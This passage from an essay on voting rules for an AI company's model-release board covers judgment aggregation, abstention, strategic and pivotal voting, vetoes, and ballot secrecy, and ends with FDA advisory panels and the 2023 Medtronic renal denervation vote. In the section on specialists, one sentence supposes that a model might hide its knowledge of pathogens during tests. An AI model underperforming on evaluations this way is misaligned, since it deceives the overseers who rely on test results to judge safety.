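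| The same nine; majority of members present on each premise | 28.4% | 0.2% |
| The same nine; majority of votes cast on release | 20.2% | 0.3% |
| The same nine; weighted votes on each premise | 84.4% | 7.5% |
| Four answer A, four B, one both; majority of votes cast on each premise | 85.9% | 6.8% |

When three specialists and three generalists vote on each premise, the weights matter only in a tie, which the side with more specialists wins. If the premise is true, the vote is tied 13% of the time. A board that dislikes weighted votes can get the same benefit by having an odd number of people vote on each premise, as in the last row.

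Weights also give members a reason to hide an answer. In an example by Terzopoulou and Endriss, one member answers only A and is reliable enough to outweigh the other two, who have views on both premises. If those two disagree about B, the vote on B is tied, and the rule breaks the tie at random. One of them can win the vote on B by withholding her answer on A, which could not have changed the result on A. The rule then weights her answer on B as a specialist's, although she knows no more about B than before. She can't do this if the board assigns the questions in advance, and Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that members who want the board to share their views then do best by answering honestly.

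### How many specialists a board needs

Whether a board should divide the premises among its members depends on how much accuracy they lose by judging both. If they lose none, everyone should vote on both premises, because each extra vote is as good as the others. If there are two members and they lose some accuracy, each should take one premise. For three members who are right 60% of the time when they judge both, Terzopoulou and Endriss find that two should specialise if doing so raises their accuracy to at least 64.8%, which is how often a majority vote by all three would be right on a premise.

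For nine members, they list four specialists on each premise and one generalist as the best division at every level of accuracy they tried. Their own formula does not support this when judging both premises lowers competence only slightly. In one of their cases, members have a competence of 0.8 when they judge one premise and 0.74 when they judge both. If all nine judge both, the majority is right about a premise 94.3% of the time, against 93.3% for the recommended division. When specialists have a competence of 0.8, the division is better than having everyone judge both only if judging both lowers competence below about 0.73.

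A board that fears a false go should combine specialisation with a higher threshold. In the example with a 300-billion-dollar harm, the simple rule of six votes out of nine on each premise cost 0.72 billion dollars per proposal. The cost falls to 0.59 billion if four specialists and one generalist vote on each premise, with the same competences of 0.8 and 0.7, and the board requires four of the five votes. It then approves 48% of safe models and 0.6% of models with one fault. But if the specialists are no better than generalists, the cost rises to 0.93 billion, almost as much as never releasing anything. A company should therefore have some evidence that its specialists judge better, such as a record of past predictions about test results, before it relies on them this way.

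Terzopoulou and Endriss acknowledge that they assume all members are equally accurate and that the group knows how accurate they are. They expect a weighted majority to remain the best rule even if members differ in accuracy and there are more premises. Directors' mistakes probably depend more on which questions they answer than on how many, since a biologist asked a single question about alignment would still do badly.

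### Leaving each premise to its own specialists

A board can go further and let only specialists vote on each question. List calls this the *distributed premise-based procedure* in *Group knowledge and group rationality*. The group splits into one subgroup per premise, each subgroup decides its premise by majority vote, and the final decision follows logically from those decisions. List compares it to high-energy physics at CERN, where an experiment depends on many people who each master a part of it.

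Specialists gain accuracy by concentrating on one premise, but each premise gets fewer votes. List proves that for any group there is a level of competence above which the gain outweighs the loss. In groups of about 50 whose members have a competence of 0.6 as generalists, specialists need about 0.64 if there are two premises, 0.67 if there are three and 0.69 if there are four. If the generalists have a competence of 0.75, specialists need 0.83, 0.88 and 0.91 for two, three and four premises.

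List considers these gains modest. A small board needs a similar gain. If nine directors, each with a competence of 0.7, vote on three premises, the majority is right about each premise 90.1% of the time. For a majority of three specialists to match that, each needs a competence of about 0.81.

That comparison assumes independent errors. If errors are correlated, the case for specialists is stronger. When the errors of nine generalists correlate at 0.4, their majority is wrong 26% of the time. Three specialists who are each right 80% of the time, with the same correlation, have a majority that is wrong 18% of the time. Even if the three always made the same mistakes, they would be wrong only 20% of the time.

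The main risk is that the procedure gives power to a few people and to whoever selects them. If three specialists vote on a premise, two of them can block a release, whereas a simple majority of the full board of nine would take five. If directors are equally likely to vote yes or no, each specialist has the deciding vote on their premise 50% of the time, compared with 27% for a member of the full board.

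List uses an example of three experts on air pollution to show how much the selection can matter. They must decide whether pollution exceeds a certain level and whether that level would harm residents' health. The first expert accepts both claims, the second only the claim about the level, and the third only the claim about health. If the first expert judges the level and the second judges the effect on health, the panel finds no danger. If the third judges the effect on health instead, the panel finds a danger. A chief executive who knows the directors' views could likewise choose specialists to get the desired result, so the charter should assign specialists to premises before the test results arrive.

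Specialists may also miss a danger that falls between their fields. For example, a model might hide its knowledge of pathogens during tests. The biosecurity group could trust the results, while the alignment group never looks at biology. Keeping at least one generalist in each vote gives the board some protection against this.

Instead of abstaining, a director could hand their vote on one question to a colleague. Christoff and Grossi study a system in which the colleague can pass the vote on again. Under a majority of members present, delegating would stop specialists' abstentions from counting as no votes, but it concentrates power. In the profile above, A would fail by five votes to four if all three alignment specialists gave their votes on it to the biosecurity specialist who rejected it, and pass by seven to two if they chose one who accepted it.

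Delegations can also form a circle in which nobody votes. If members chose at random among voting yes, voting no and delegating to any one colleague, a board of nine would have a 13% chance of casting no votes. Christoff and Grossi caution that real members would not choose at random. A more likely problem on a release board is that delegation leaves a director with contradictory answers. For example, a director who accepts A and opposes release might delegate B to a colleague who accepts it.

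### Whether leaving a question open avoids the impossibility theorem

List and Pettit's impossibility theorem assumes that the board answers every question. Gärdenfors, in *A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences*, calls this a "strong and unnatural assumption", because a group has no reason to form an opinion when none of its members has one. A board might hope to avoid the impossibility by leaving the hardest questions open.

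Gärdenfors dropped the requirement for both the members and the group, but kept *deductive closure*, the condition that the group must accept whatever follows from what it has already accepted. A board that accepts A and B, for instance, must accept the release. He found that a voting rule that decides each proposition separately must then be an *oligarchy*, in which a fixed set of members can settle any question by agreeing. If the rule treats all members equally, that set is the whole group, and only a unanimous vote is sure to settle anything.

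His proof assumes infinitely many propositions, which no board has. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, removed that assumption and got a stricter result, in which the group accepts exactly what all the oligarchs accept and leaves everything else open. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*, reached the closely related conclusion that when logical links between questions lead to a dictatorship if everyone must answer, the same links lead to an oligarchy if abstention is possible.

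How far this applies to a release board depends on whether it uses the same rule for every question. If it does, the three propositions "A", "B" and "release" are linked closely enough for Dietrich and List's theorem to apply, and equal treatment leaves only unanimity. If the board may use a different rule for each question, the theorem no longer covers these propositions. But if every member answers every question and the board sets a fixed number of votes for each answer, the inequalities given earlier still require nine votes to accept A, B or the release, and only the number needed to reject them can be lower.

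Letting members abstain does not help either. Dietrich and List show that the result still holds if the board's answer to a question can depend on both yes and no votes, as it does under a majority of votes cast. Unanimity would be useless for a board of specialists. If the alignment specialists always abstain on A and the biosecurity specialists on B, neither premise will ever get all nine directors' votes, so the board will never approve a release.

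Dietrich and List conclude that a group must either relax deductive closure or stop deciding each question separately. The rule described earlier, which requires seven votes for every answer, relaxes closure. Suppose five directors accept both premises, two accept only A and two accept only B. Each premise then passes with seven votes, but the release has only five and stays undecided. The board has found that the model meets both conditions and still does not release it. These results are logically consistent, but the company would find them hard to explain to anyone who read the minutes.

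The premise-based procedure instead uses the votes on A and B to decide the release. It works with specialists as long as somebody votes on each premise and the charter specifies what happens if too few do. If the biosecurity group fails to reach its quorum, the board can still reject the release based on a no vote on alignment, but a yes vote leaves the decision open, and the default outcome then applies.

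## Why members abstain or vote against their own judgment

Most of the examples so far assume that directors vote according to their judgment and abstain only when they have no view. But a director who only wants the right decision can still have good reason to abstain, or even to vote to release a model that seems unsafe. Other directors do the same things to avoid blame or please an employer. These motives matter when designing a voting rule, because how well a method of counting abstentions works depends on why directors abstain.

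### Voting as if the vote decides

A member's vote is pivotal only if the other votes leave the result undecided. Those votes are also evidence about the model, so a member who cares only about the decision should ask what would probably be true of the model if their own vote were pivotal. Game theorists call this *pivotal reasoning*.

Suppose that the board of nine must vote unanimously to release a model, that safe and unsafe models are equally common, and that one director judges the model unsafe. Her vote matters only if the other eight all vote yes. If they vote honestly and each director is right 70% of the time, the odds that the model is safe are then about 377 to 1, even after counting her own judgment. She is almost certainly wrong in the only case where her vote matters, so she should vote yes.

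*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) compares this to bidding for an oil lease. Each bidder privately estimates the lease's value, and the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated it most. A careful bidder assumes in advance that winning would mean every rival had a lower estimate, and so bids less. Few people find this reasoning natural, and political scientists still dispute whether real voters use it.

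### The swing voter's curse

Pivotal reasoning can also lead a member to abstain. Take a board of three in which one member, the expert, is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time. Half of the models are safe, the two kinds of error are equally bad, and a tie means no-go. If all three vote, the majority is right when both of the weaker members are right, or when one of them and the expert are:

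$$0.6^2 + 2\times 0.6\times 0.4\times 0.9 = 0.792$$

| Who votes | Right decisions, majority of votes cast | Right decisions, majority of all three members |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 79% | 79% |
| The expert and one other | 75% | 75% |
| Only the expert | 90% | 50% |

If the two weaker members abstain and the board counts only votes cast, the expert decides alone and the board is right 90% of the time. Neither weaker member would gain by voting, because that vote could change the result only by contradicting the expert, and when the two disagree, the expert is right 86% of the time. A poorly informed member whose vote changes the result has probably cancelled a better-informed vote, a problem Feddersen and Pesendorfer call the *swing voter's curse*.

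The gain disappears when abstentions count as no votes. The expert then casts only one of the two yes votes needed for a release, so the board releases nothing and is right only about the half of the models that are unsafe. A weak member who stays in the room cannot defer to the expert by abstaining if the rule requires a majority of all members or of members present.

If only one weak member abstains, the decision suffers under either rule, because the expert and the other weak member can block each other. Everyone voting is therefore also a stable outcome, since a weak member does worse by abstaining alone than by voting. All three members would prefer that both weak members abstain, but those two have to coordinate, which is easier if they can talk.

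The 90% also depends on treating both errors as equally bad. In the example with a 300-billion-dollar harm, a yes from this expert alone is not enough evidence to justify a release. The board should release a model only if all three members vote yes, which costs 0.88 billion dollars per proposal, compared with 1.60 billion if the expert decides alone. Even a weak doubt is useful when a wrong release would be very costly, so a director on such a board should be less willing to abstain than the theory of elections suggests.

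Feddersen and Pesendorfer wanted to explain why people who are already in the voting booth leave part of the ballot blank. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment that came first on the same ballot. The effort of voting cannot explain the difference.

In their main example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative whose cost may be high or low. Everyone would prefer the status quo if the cost is high and the alternative if it is low. At least one voter knows the cost, and the uninformed voters think there is a 90% chance that it is high. If all the uninformed voters back the status quo, one of them can cast the deciding vote only when some informed voters have chosen the alternative, which means that the cost is low. Each uninformed voter would then do better to vote for the alternative. But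 if they all did that, each would do better to vote for the status quo. They can avoid this problem by abstaining, which leaves the decision to those who know the cost.

*The Swing Voter's Curse* also considers partisans, who vote the same way whatever the facts. If partisans give one side an advantage, uninformed voters do best when just enough of them vote for the other side to cancel it and the rest abstain. A comment with the same title by Fey and Kim (2000) addresses an error in the paper. The laboratory tests do not rely on the original proofs, because the experimenters worked out the predictions for small groups separately.

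### Laboratory elections with uninformed voters

*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) reports the first experiment on the theory, with 56 Princeton students in groups of seven. A die roll chose one of two jars for each group. Each student then drew one ball from the chosen jar without seeing the rest. A quarter of the balls had a colour that identified the jar, and the others were white and gave no information about it. Without talking, the students each voted for jar 1, voted for jar 2 or abstained. Everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority chose the right jar and 5 cents if it did not.

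In some rounds the computer added two or four votes for jar 1, as partisans would. In half of the sessions the jars were equally likely, and in the other half jar 1 had a 5/9 probability. Students who knew the answer voted for it every time. The table shows what the uninformed students did, with the theory's prediction in brackets.

| Probability of jar 1 | Computer votes for jar 1 | Abstained | Voted for jar 2 | Voted for jar 1 |
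|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 91% (100%) | 8% (0%) | under 1% (0%) |
| 1/2 | 2 | 51% (64%) | 43% (36%) | 6% (0%) |
| 1/2 | 4 | 19% (24%) | 77% (76%) | 4% (0%) |
| 5/9 | 0 | 73% (100%) | 7% (0%) | 20% (0%) |
| 5/9 | 2 | 63% (67%) | 30% (33%) | 6% (0%) |
| 5/9 | 4 | 38% (27%) | 58% (73%) | 4% (0%) |

The rows with a probability of 5/9 are the better test, because someone who backs the likelier jar would vote for jar 1 in all of them. Once the computer voted for jar 1, most of the uninformed students who voted at all chose jar 2, against their own best guess. The results fit the prediction less well without computer votes, when a fifth of the uninformed students backed the likelier jar. These votes led some groups to the wrong answer. When exactly one student knew the answer and the computer cast no votes, the group should always have been right, but it was right only 87.5% of the time with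 equally likely jars and 75% of the time otherwise.

The second and fifth rows of the table have seven students and two computer votes. They resemble a board of nine on which two directors vote for every release because they want the revenue. A director with no opinion of the model then has a reason to vote no to cancel out one of their votes. The minutes would show doubts about the model that nobody had, and the company's engineers might look for a fault.

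The same researchers repeated the experiment with much larger groups at New York University. In *Information and Pivotal Voter Models in Large Laboratory Elections* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2007), 17 or 21 students voted alongside 0, 6 or 12 partisan votes cast by computer. Without partisan votes, 83% to 88% of uninformed students abstained. With 12, between 13% and 31% abstained, and most of the rest voted against the partisans. But up to 21% of uninformed students voted with the partisans, which nobody should do under the theory. The corrected version, *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* (2008), reports that groups made worse decisions as the number of partisans grew, with a steeper decline than the theory predicts.

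The students in these experiments either knew the answer for certain or knew nothing, and they knew which group they were in. Directors have partial knowledge and may misjudge how much they have. An expert who is right 90% of the time and a colleague who is right 80% of the time may both be worth hearing.

### Committees that defer too much

Morton and Tyran (2008), in *Let the Experts Decide?*, studied this more realistic case with 141 people in Copenhagen. Participants stayed in the same groups of three for all 60 rounds without knowing who else was in their group. In each round, they had to work out which of two boxes held a prize. Each person received a private hint and knew how reliable all three hints were, but saw only their own. Each member gained 30 points if the majority was correct and lost 70 if it was wrong.

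| Reliability of the three hints | Less informed members who abstained | Expected accuracy if all vote | Expected accuracy if only the best informed vote | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.65, 0.65 | 92% | 83% | 90% | 87% |
| 0.83, 0.79, 0.79 | 42% | 90% | 83% | 84% |
| 0.83, 0.83, 0.79 | 32% | 91% | 83% | 86% |

In the first setting, the less informed members were right to defer to the expert, and nearly all of them did. In the second, the expert was barely better informed than the others and all three should have voted, but the less informed members abstained 42% of the time. Of the 72 people who faced both settings, 47% mostly abstained in both.

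The third setting is the clearest evidence that members abstain out of habit, because the odds there favor voting if the two experts also vote. The third member's vote matters only when the experts disagree, and a hint that is right 79% of the time is then better than a coin toss. The third member still abstained in about a third of cases. When all three members had equally good hints, only 6% to 7% of them abstained, so the presence of someone better informed kept people from voting.

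Deference explains only part of the loss of accuracy. Groups whose members all had a reliability of 0.79 should have been right 89% of the time but were right only 83% of the time, partly because some people voted against their own hints.

For a group of three, Morton and Tyran derive the same condition for deferring that followed from the optimal weights earlier: two members who are each right 70% of the time should defer to the third only if the third is right more than about 84.5% of the time. On a larger board the expert has to be better still, because more colleagues have information to contribute. If one of nine directors is right 90% of the time and the other eight 60% of the time, a majority of all nine is right 80% of the time, which is worse than the expert alone, so the eight should abstain. If the eight are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time and they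 should all vote. Directors who defer to a colleague with a strong reputation could therefore easily make the board's decisions less accurate.

In *Aggregating Information by Voting*, McMurray (2012) models elections in which expertise varies continuously from person to person. The least informed citizens abstain in deference to the rest, but those with moderate expertise keep voting no matter how many experts there are. Turnout in simple versions of the model stays at about 50% to 60%.

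The options on a board's ballot can affect how many uninformed members vote. Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro found in a pen-and-paper experiment that adding an explicit "nil vote" reduced the number of uninformed and invalid votes, whether or not voting was compulsory. This supports Bentham's proposal of a third list for undecided members. Some people apparently cast uninformed votes because abstaining seems improper, and they can see from a printed option that it is acceptable.

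Permission to abstain might also make members less diligent. *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?* finds two opposing effects in theory. People who may abstain are less likely to inform themselves, because information is useful only if they also take the trouble to vote. But with fewer voters, each vote is more likely to decide the result, which makes information more valuable. Allowing abstention lowers the level of information when information is easy to get and raises it when information is hard to get. Directors can vote without effort but have to read hundreds of pages of test results to be informed, so the theory slightly favours allowing abstention.

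### Unanimity and the innocent defendant

Unanimity may not protect anyone if pivotal reasoning leads a doubtful director to vote yes. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) makes this argument about juries. A conviction needs every juror's vote, as a release does on a board that requires unanimity. Convicting a defendant therefore corresponds to releasing a model, and a guilty defendant to a safe model. Convicting an innocent defendant is a false go, like releasing an unsafe model, and acquitting a guilty one is a false no-go, like withholding a safe model.

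The director in the earlier example should vote yes if the other eight vote honestly. But if all nine reason that way, everyone votes yes on everything and the eight votes no longer tell her anything. In equilibrium, where no member can do better by voting differently, members who judge the model unsafe vote yes with some probability $\sigma$. It has to be just high enough that eight yes votes leave a doubtful member indifferent:

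$$\left(\frac{p+(1-p)\sigma}{(1-p)+p\,\sigma}\right)^{n-1}\frac{1-p}{p}=R$$

Here $R$ again combines the prior with the harm from each of the two errors. The fraction in the large brackets measures how strongly one yes vote indicates that the model is safe, and it shrinks as $\sigma$ rises. For nine members with a competence of 0.7 and $R=1$, $\sigma$ is 0.77, so a director who thinks the model is unsafe votes to release it about three times in four. The table compares this with honest voting. A similar calculation gives the figures for a threshold of seven.

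| Yes votes required | False go, honest | False no-go, honest | False go, strategic | False no-go, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 53.7% | 11.1% | 27.7% |
| 9 | under 0.01% | 96.0% | 20.0% | 48.0% |

Raising the share of votes needed for release makes mistaken releases rarer if directors vote honestly, but more common if they vote strategically. Under unanimity, strategic voting also leads to more mistaken releases as the board grows. The rate is 14% on a board of three, 20% on a board of nine and about 23% on a very large one. Under any lower threshold set as a fixed share of the votes, errors nearly disappear as the board grows.

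Under unanimity, strategic voting halves the rate of false no-gos and lowers the average of the two error rates from 48% to 34%. But the company loses the near-certainty that an unsafe model would be blocked, and that near-certainty is probably why it chose unanimity.

The result depends on the directors weighing the two errors equally. In the example with a 300-billion-dollar harm, where $R$ is about 16, a doubtful director under unanimity votes yes only 29% of the time. The board then releases 0.2% of unsafe models and 11% of safe ones, at a cost of 0.87 billion dollars per proposal. Requiring seven votes lowers the cost to 0.57 billion dollars and gives nobody a reason to vote against their own judgment. Under that rule, a member's vote changes the outcome only when exactly six of the other eight have voted yes. A seventh yes then makes the evidence strong enough to release the model,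 while a third no leaves it too weak.

In general, if members share the same aims and err independently, the threshold that minimises the expected cost is also the one at which each member does best by voting honestly, provided the others do. The earlier table of best thresholds therefore also shows when a voting rule encourages honest votes. With a competence of 0.7, a unanimity rule on a board of nine does so only if $R$ lies between 377 and 2,050.

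A threshold that is too low distorts votes in the other direction. If the same board decides by simple majority, a director who thinks the model is safe should vote no 37% of the time, because a five-to-four vote is too weak a basis for release. Voting this way cuts the cost from $1.58 billion to $0.84 billion. Strategic voting can partly make up for a badly chosen threshold, but requiring seven votes and having directors vote honestly would still work better, and the minutes would record what they actually thought.

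### What discussion changes

Jurors and directors both talk before they vote. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) responds to the argument against unanimity by adding communication and mistrials to the model. He identified conditions under which each juror does best by voting honestly, and found that unanimity minimises the probability of a wrong verdict when jurors do so in these settings.

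A straw poll lets directors learn what their colleagues think before the binding vote. Suppose that five of the nine directors say in a poll that the model is safe, and that all nine weigh the two errors equally. Everyone then knows that the evidence slightly favours release, so all nine vote yes. With such a poll, a board that requires unanimity errs 9.9% of the time in each direction, the same as under a simple majority. The voting threshold therefore makes little difference if directors share the same aims and speak honestly.

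Jurors must also be unanimous to acquit, so a divided jury results in a mistrial, which changes the calculation. A board could copy this by making a no-go decision final only if all nine members vote no, and by ordering new tests after any divided vote. If members voted honestly and each round brought fresh, independent evidence, the board would make a mistake about once in 2,050 decisions, but it would need about 25 rounds of testing per model. On a real board, mostly the same people would vote in the second round with mostly the same test results, so the gain would be much smaller.

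The argument from discussion is weaker when directors differ in how much risk they accept. Under a simple majority, a director who worries more than her colleagues about releasing an unsafe model has a reason to say in the straw poll that a model is unsafe even when she thinks it is safe. Under unanimity she can be frank, because she can block the release at the final vote. But colleagues who want the release then have a reason to overstate their confidence to win her over. Feddersen later said that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought" (Chen 2002, *Judging the Jury Vote*).

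Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the jury theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. People in groups of three or six each received a hint that was right 70% of the time. The groups decided by majority or unanimity, some of them after a straw poll, and nobody could abstain. For groups that needed unanimity and had no poll, the theory predicts that 31% of people whose hint pointed to "innocent" will vote to "convict" in groups of three, and 65% in groups of six. Between a third and a half of them did. This is good evidence that ordinary people vote against their own information when the voting rule rewards it.

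The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well. Wrong convictions were rarer under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. A single member who always votes their own judgment can block a unanimous decision, and real groups usually contain one. A release board that requires unanimity would therefore probably have a lower rate of false gos than the 20% in the table, and a higher rate of false no-gos.

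In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) let groups chat freely before voting. Discussion improved decisions under every rule and greatly reduced the differences between majority, two-thirds and unanimity. People mostly told the truth about their hints, even when their interests conflicted. On this evidence, how a board discusses a model before voting may matter more than whether release requires six votes or seven.

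### A majority with a veto

Some boards want every member to be able to stop a release. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, argue against using unanimity for this. Their alternative lets each member vote yes, vote no or veto. The proposal passes if enough members vote yes and nobody vetoes it.

Under a unanimity rule, a member with a slight doubt must either hide it or block the whole proposal. With a separate veto, the member can vote no and leave the decision to the majority. If the nine directors share the same aims and a simple majority is the right threshold, nobody needs the veto, everyone votes honestly and each error rate is 9.9%, compared with 20% and 48% for strategic voting under unanimity. Members with strong reasons of their own can still block a proposal. In a 2017 laboratory test by the same researchers, groups with a majority rule and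 a veto did better than groups that needed unanimity.

A permanent member of the UN Security Council that dislikes a resolution can, in practice, abstain without blocking it instead of using its veto. The Council needs vetoes because its members have separate national interests. A board's directors are supposed to share one aim, so the case for giving each of them a veto is weaker.

The case for a veto is strongest when a director has evidence they can't share. Suppose one director knows from confidential work for a government that the model is dangerous but isn't allowed to say why. If the other eight vote honestly and five yes votes are enough, they will outvote that director on 5.8% of such models. A veto would prevent this. But it would also let a director with shares in a rival company stop every release, and directors might come to use it whenever they opposed a release, which would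 turn the rule back into unanimity. Requiring a written reason for each veto, to be read by someone with the necessary clearance, would limit both problems.

### Blame, careers and loyalty

The models so far give members no private stake in how they vote. Real directors have one, and it does not have to be large. Suppose that a director judges a model unsafe, that safe and unsafe models are equally common, and that the other eight vote honestly under a simple majority. Her vote decides the result 13.6% of the time. She is right 70% of the time and wrong 30% of the time, so voting no instead of yes makes a wrong decision less likely by

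$$0.136\times(0.7-0.3)=0.054$$

A board member who opposes a release still does better for herself by voting yes if avoiding conflict with the chief executive matters to her more than about 5% as much as avoiding a wrong decision. This incentive is stronger on a large board, because each member has less effect on the result but faces the same personal consequences for dissenting.

Fear of blame can push a member towards either a yes or a no. Outsiders can see a mistaken release more easily than a mistaken refusal, so a director who worries about public reputation will lean towards voting no. Inside the company, however, everyone can see who delayed a launch. An employee whose seat depends on the company's leadership, as seats on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group do, has more to fear from colleagues than from the public. Abstaining offers some protection from both kinds of blame, because the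 member has neither approved a harmful model nor openly blocked a profitable one.

Directors who want to look competent have another reason to conform. Observers seldom find out whether an unreleased model was safe, so they may judge directors by whether they agreed with the rest. This is reasonable when members' errors are independent. If nine members are each right 70% of the time, a lone dissenter is right less than 0.3% of the time. But when their errors are correlated, a lone dissenter is right far more often, and the board most needs to hear dissent in those cases.

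Loyalty or mild disapproval can turn no votes into abstentions, and the effect depends heavily on the counting rule. Suppose each director who judges a model unsafe abstains half the time to avoid openly voting no. If the board counts only votes cast, it releases 35% of unsafe models instead of 9.9%, while false no-gos fall from 9.9% to 3.2%. If a go needs a majority of all nine members, neither rate changes.

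The board should leave an abstention out of the count if the member knows too little to vote, and count it as a no if the member is unconvinced but reluctant to say so. A rule that treats all abstentions alike can't do both, so a charter could have abstaining members record either "no informed view" or "not satisfied that the model is safe", and count only the second as a no. Some directors would still choose the label that suited them, but their choice would be recorded under their name.

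### Published and secret votes

Votes in the minutes can understate disagreement. The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve. In *The FOMC*, Ellen Meade (2005) compared its members' votes from 1989 to 1997 with transcripts of their discussions. Members formally dissented less than 8% of the time but voiced disagreement over interest rates about 30% of the time. A release board with similar habits could approve a model by nine votes to none even though two or three directors had argued against it.

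Publishing the discussion as well may lead members to conform earlier, during the discussion itself. In 1993 the committee's members learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair's proposals. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found that newer members conformed more but also prepared better, and judged the better preparation to be the larger effect.

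Publishing individual votes can make members more loyal to their party. The upper house of the Swiss parliament voted by show of hands until 2014, when it introduced electronic voting and began to publish individual votes. In *Transparency in Parliamentary Voting*, Benesch, Bütler and Hofer (2018) used video recordings to reconstruct how members had voted before the change, and found that members departed from their party's line less often after it. A director may face the same kind of pressure if the chief executive can see their vote, even if the public never learns of it.

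Experiments can compare open and secret voting more directly. Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, rewarded committee members for appearing well informed. When observers could see what each member said and how they voted, members shared less of what they knew, and the committees' error rates differed sharply from those under secrecy. Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2023), in *Public Versus Secret Voting in Committees*, allowed abstention and gave members a bias towards one option. Secret voting led to better decisions when the bias was small, and public voting did better when it was large, because competent members then had a reputation to protect.

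That distinction suits a release board fairly well. If the main danger is that directors profit from every release, naming those who approved a harmful model should restrain them. If the main danger is instead that honest directors fear the chief executive, a secret ballot protects them. A company could combine the two by hiding the votes from management at the time and publishing them by name some years later. On a board of nine, though, secrecy offers little protection when the result is nine to none or eight to one, and when the vote is closer, anyone who took part in the discussion can probably guess how each director voted.

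## What the votes of medical review panels show

AI companies do not publish their boards' votes, so the best public record of experts voting on the release of risky products comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug or high-risk medical device before a company can sell it. In difficult cases, the FDA can convene a panel of outside experts. The panel hears from the company and FDA staff, discusses the evidence in public for most of a day and then votes. The FDA publishes the transcript and each member's vote.

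### Advisory votes and the 2010 reform

The votes are advisory, and FDA makes the final decision. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends that members discuss the matter fully and then vote simultaneously. Someone then reads out each member's name and vote for the record, and members may explain their votes. The guidance rejects secret ballots because the public should know each expert's opinion. It also advises against discussing the meaning of a question once voting has begun.

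That last piece of advice addresses a problem with the older method, in which members voted aloud one after another. According to *Public and Oral Voting in FDA s’ Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010), members could slightly change the meaning of their yes or no by explaining it as they voted, so nobody could be sure that they had all answered the same question.

Before 1 May 2010, panels on medical devices voted on whether the FDA should approve a device, and on any conditions. Since then they have voted on three questions instead: whether the device is safe, whether it is effective, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. According to the FDA's *Summary of Changes to CDRH’s Advisory Committee Process*, the agency made the change because the discussion had not always matched the final vote on approval, and because the members knew more about science than about regulation.

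*PMA Advisory Panels* (Gibbs and Gibbs, 2018) compared 37 device panels from before the reform with 52 from after it. Before the reform, an average of 71% of the yes and no votes favoured approval. Afterwards, an average of 86% were favourable on safety, 78% on effectiveness and 75% on the balance of benefits and risks. The overall rise could be due to chance, or to the FDA sending stronger applications to its panels.

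Gibbs and Gibbs also say that voting in turn ended in 2010. According to the FDA, the reform replaced a simultaneous show of hands with an electronic ballot. Their earlier group, which starts in 2005, therefore probably mixes panels that voted in turn with panels that voted simultaneously, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the new questions.

### The Medtronic vote

On 23 August 2023 a panel considered a Medtronic device for treating high blood pressure. A doctor threads a catheter into the arteries of the kidneys and uses radio-frequency energy to damage nearby nerves, a procedure called renal denervation. In one of Medtronic's two main trials, the device lowered blood pressure by less than a single drug would in patients who took no blood pressure drugs. The other trial, in which patients stayed on their drugs, missed its main target.

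According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Circulatory System Devices Panel Meeting* (2023), the 13 voting members agreed unanimously that the device was safe and voted seven to six that it was effective. On whether its benefits outweighed its risks, six voted yes, six voted no and one abstained. The chair, who votes only to break a tie, voted no, making the final vote seven to six against the device.

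The table recounts the two close votes under the rules discussed earlier.

| Rule | Effective? (7 yes, 6 no) | Benefits outweigh risks? (6 yes, 6 no, 1 abstention) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast, chair breaks ties | yes | no |
| Majority of voting members present | yes | no |
| Abstention as consent | yes | yes |
| Two thirds of votes cast | no | no |
| Lead of two | no | no |
| Yes unless a majority of votes cast is against | yes | yes |

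The final row shows that the default outcome matters. If the panel had needed a majority to stop the device, the six-to-six tie would have let it through. The member who abstained could also have changed the result by voting yes, which would have left no tie for the chair to break.

The same panel had considered a rival device from Recor Medical the day before. Vascular News' *FDA panel split on risk and benefit of Symplicity Spyral renal denervation* reports that the Recor device received votes of 12 to 0 on safety, 8 to 3 with one abstention on effectiveness, and 10 to 2 that its benefits outweighed its risks.

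The panel spent much of its discussion of the Medtronic device on which patients it was for. The company had proposed it for people whose blood pressure stayed high despite drugs, or who tolerated the drugs poorly. The panel did not think the trials had studied such people, and it recommended substantial changes to the wording describing the patients. MedTech Dive quoted a financial analyst who thought the vote might have gone the other way with a different description.

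The FDA approved the device on 17 November 2023, less than three months after the vote. In its approval letter, the FDA (2023) described the device as an addition to other treatment for patients whose blood pressure remains too high despite drugs and lifestyle changes. It also ordered Medtronic to track as many as 1,300 new patients for three years, and warned that it could withdraw approval if the company did not.

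It is hard to say whether the FDA overruled its panel, because the panel voted on one proposal and the FDA approved a different one with conditions attached. A release board that can only vote yes or no on a proposal lacks this option, so it may reject a model it would have accepted for a smaller group of customers.

### Why these votes are not discursive dilemmas

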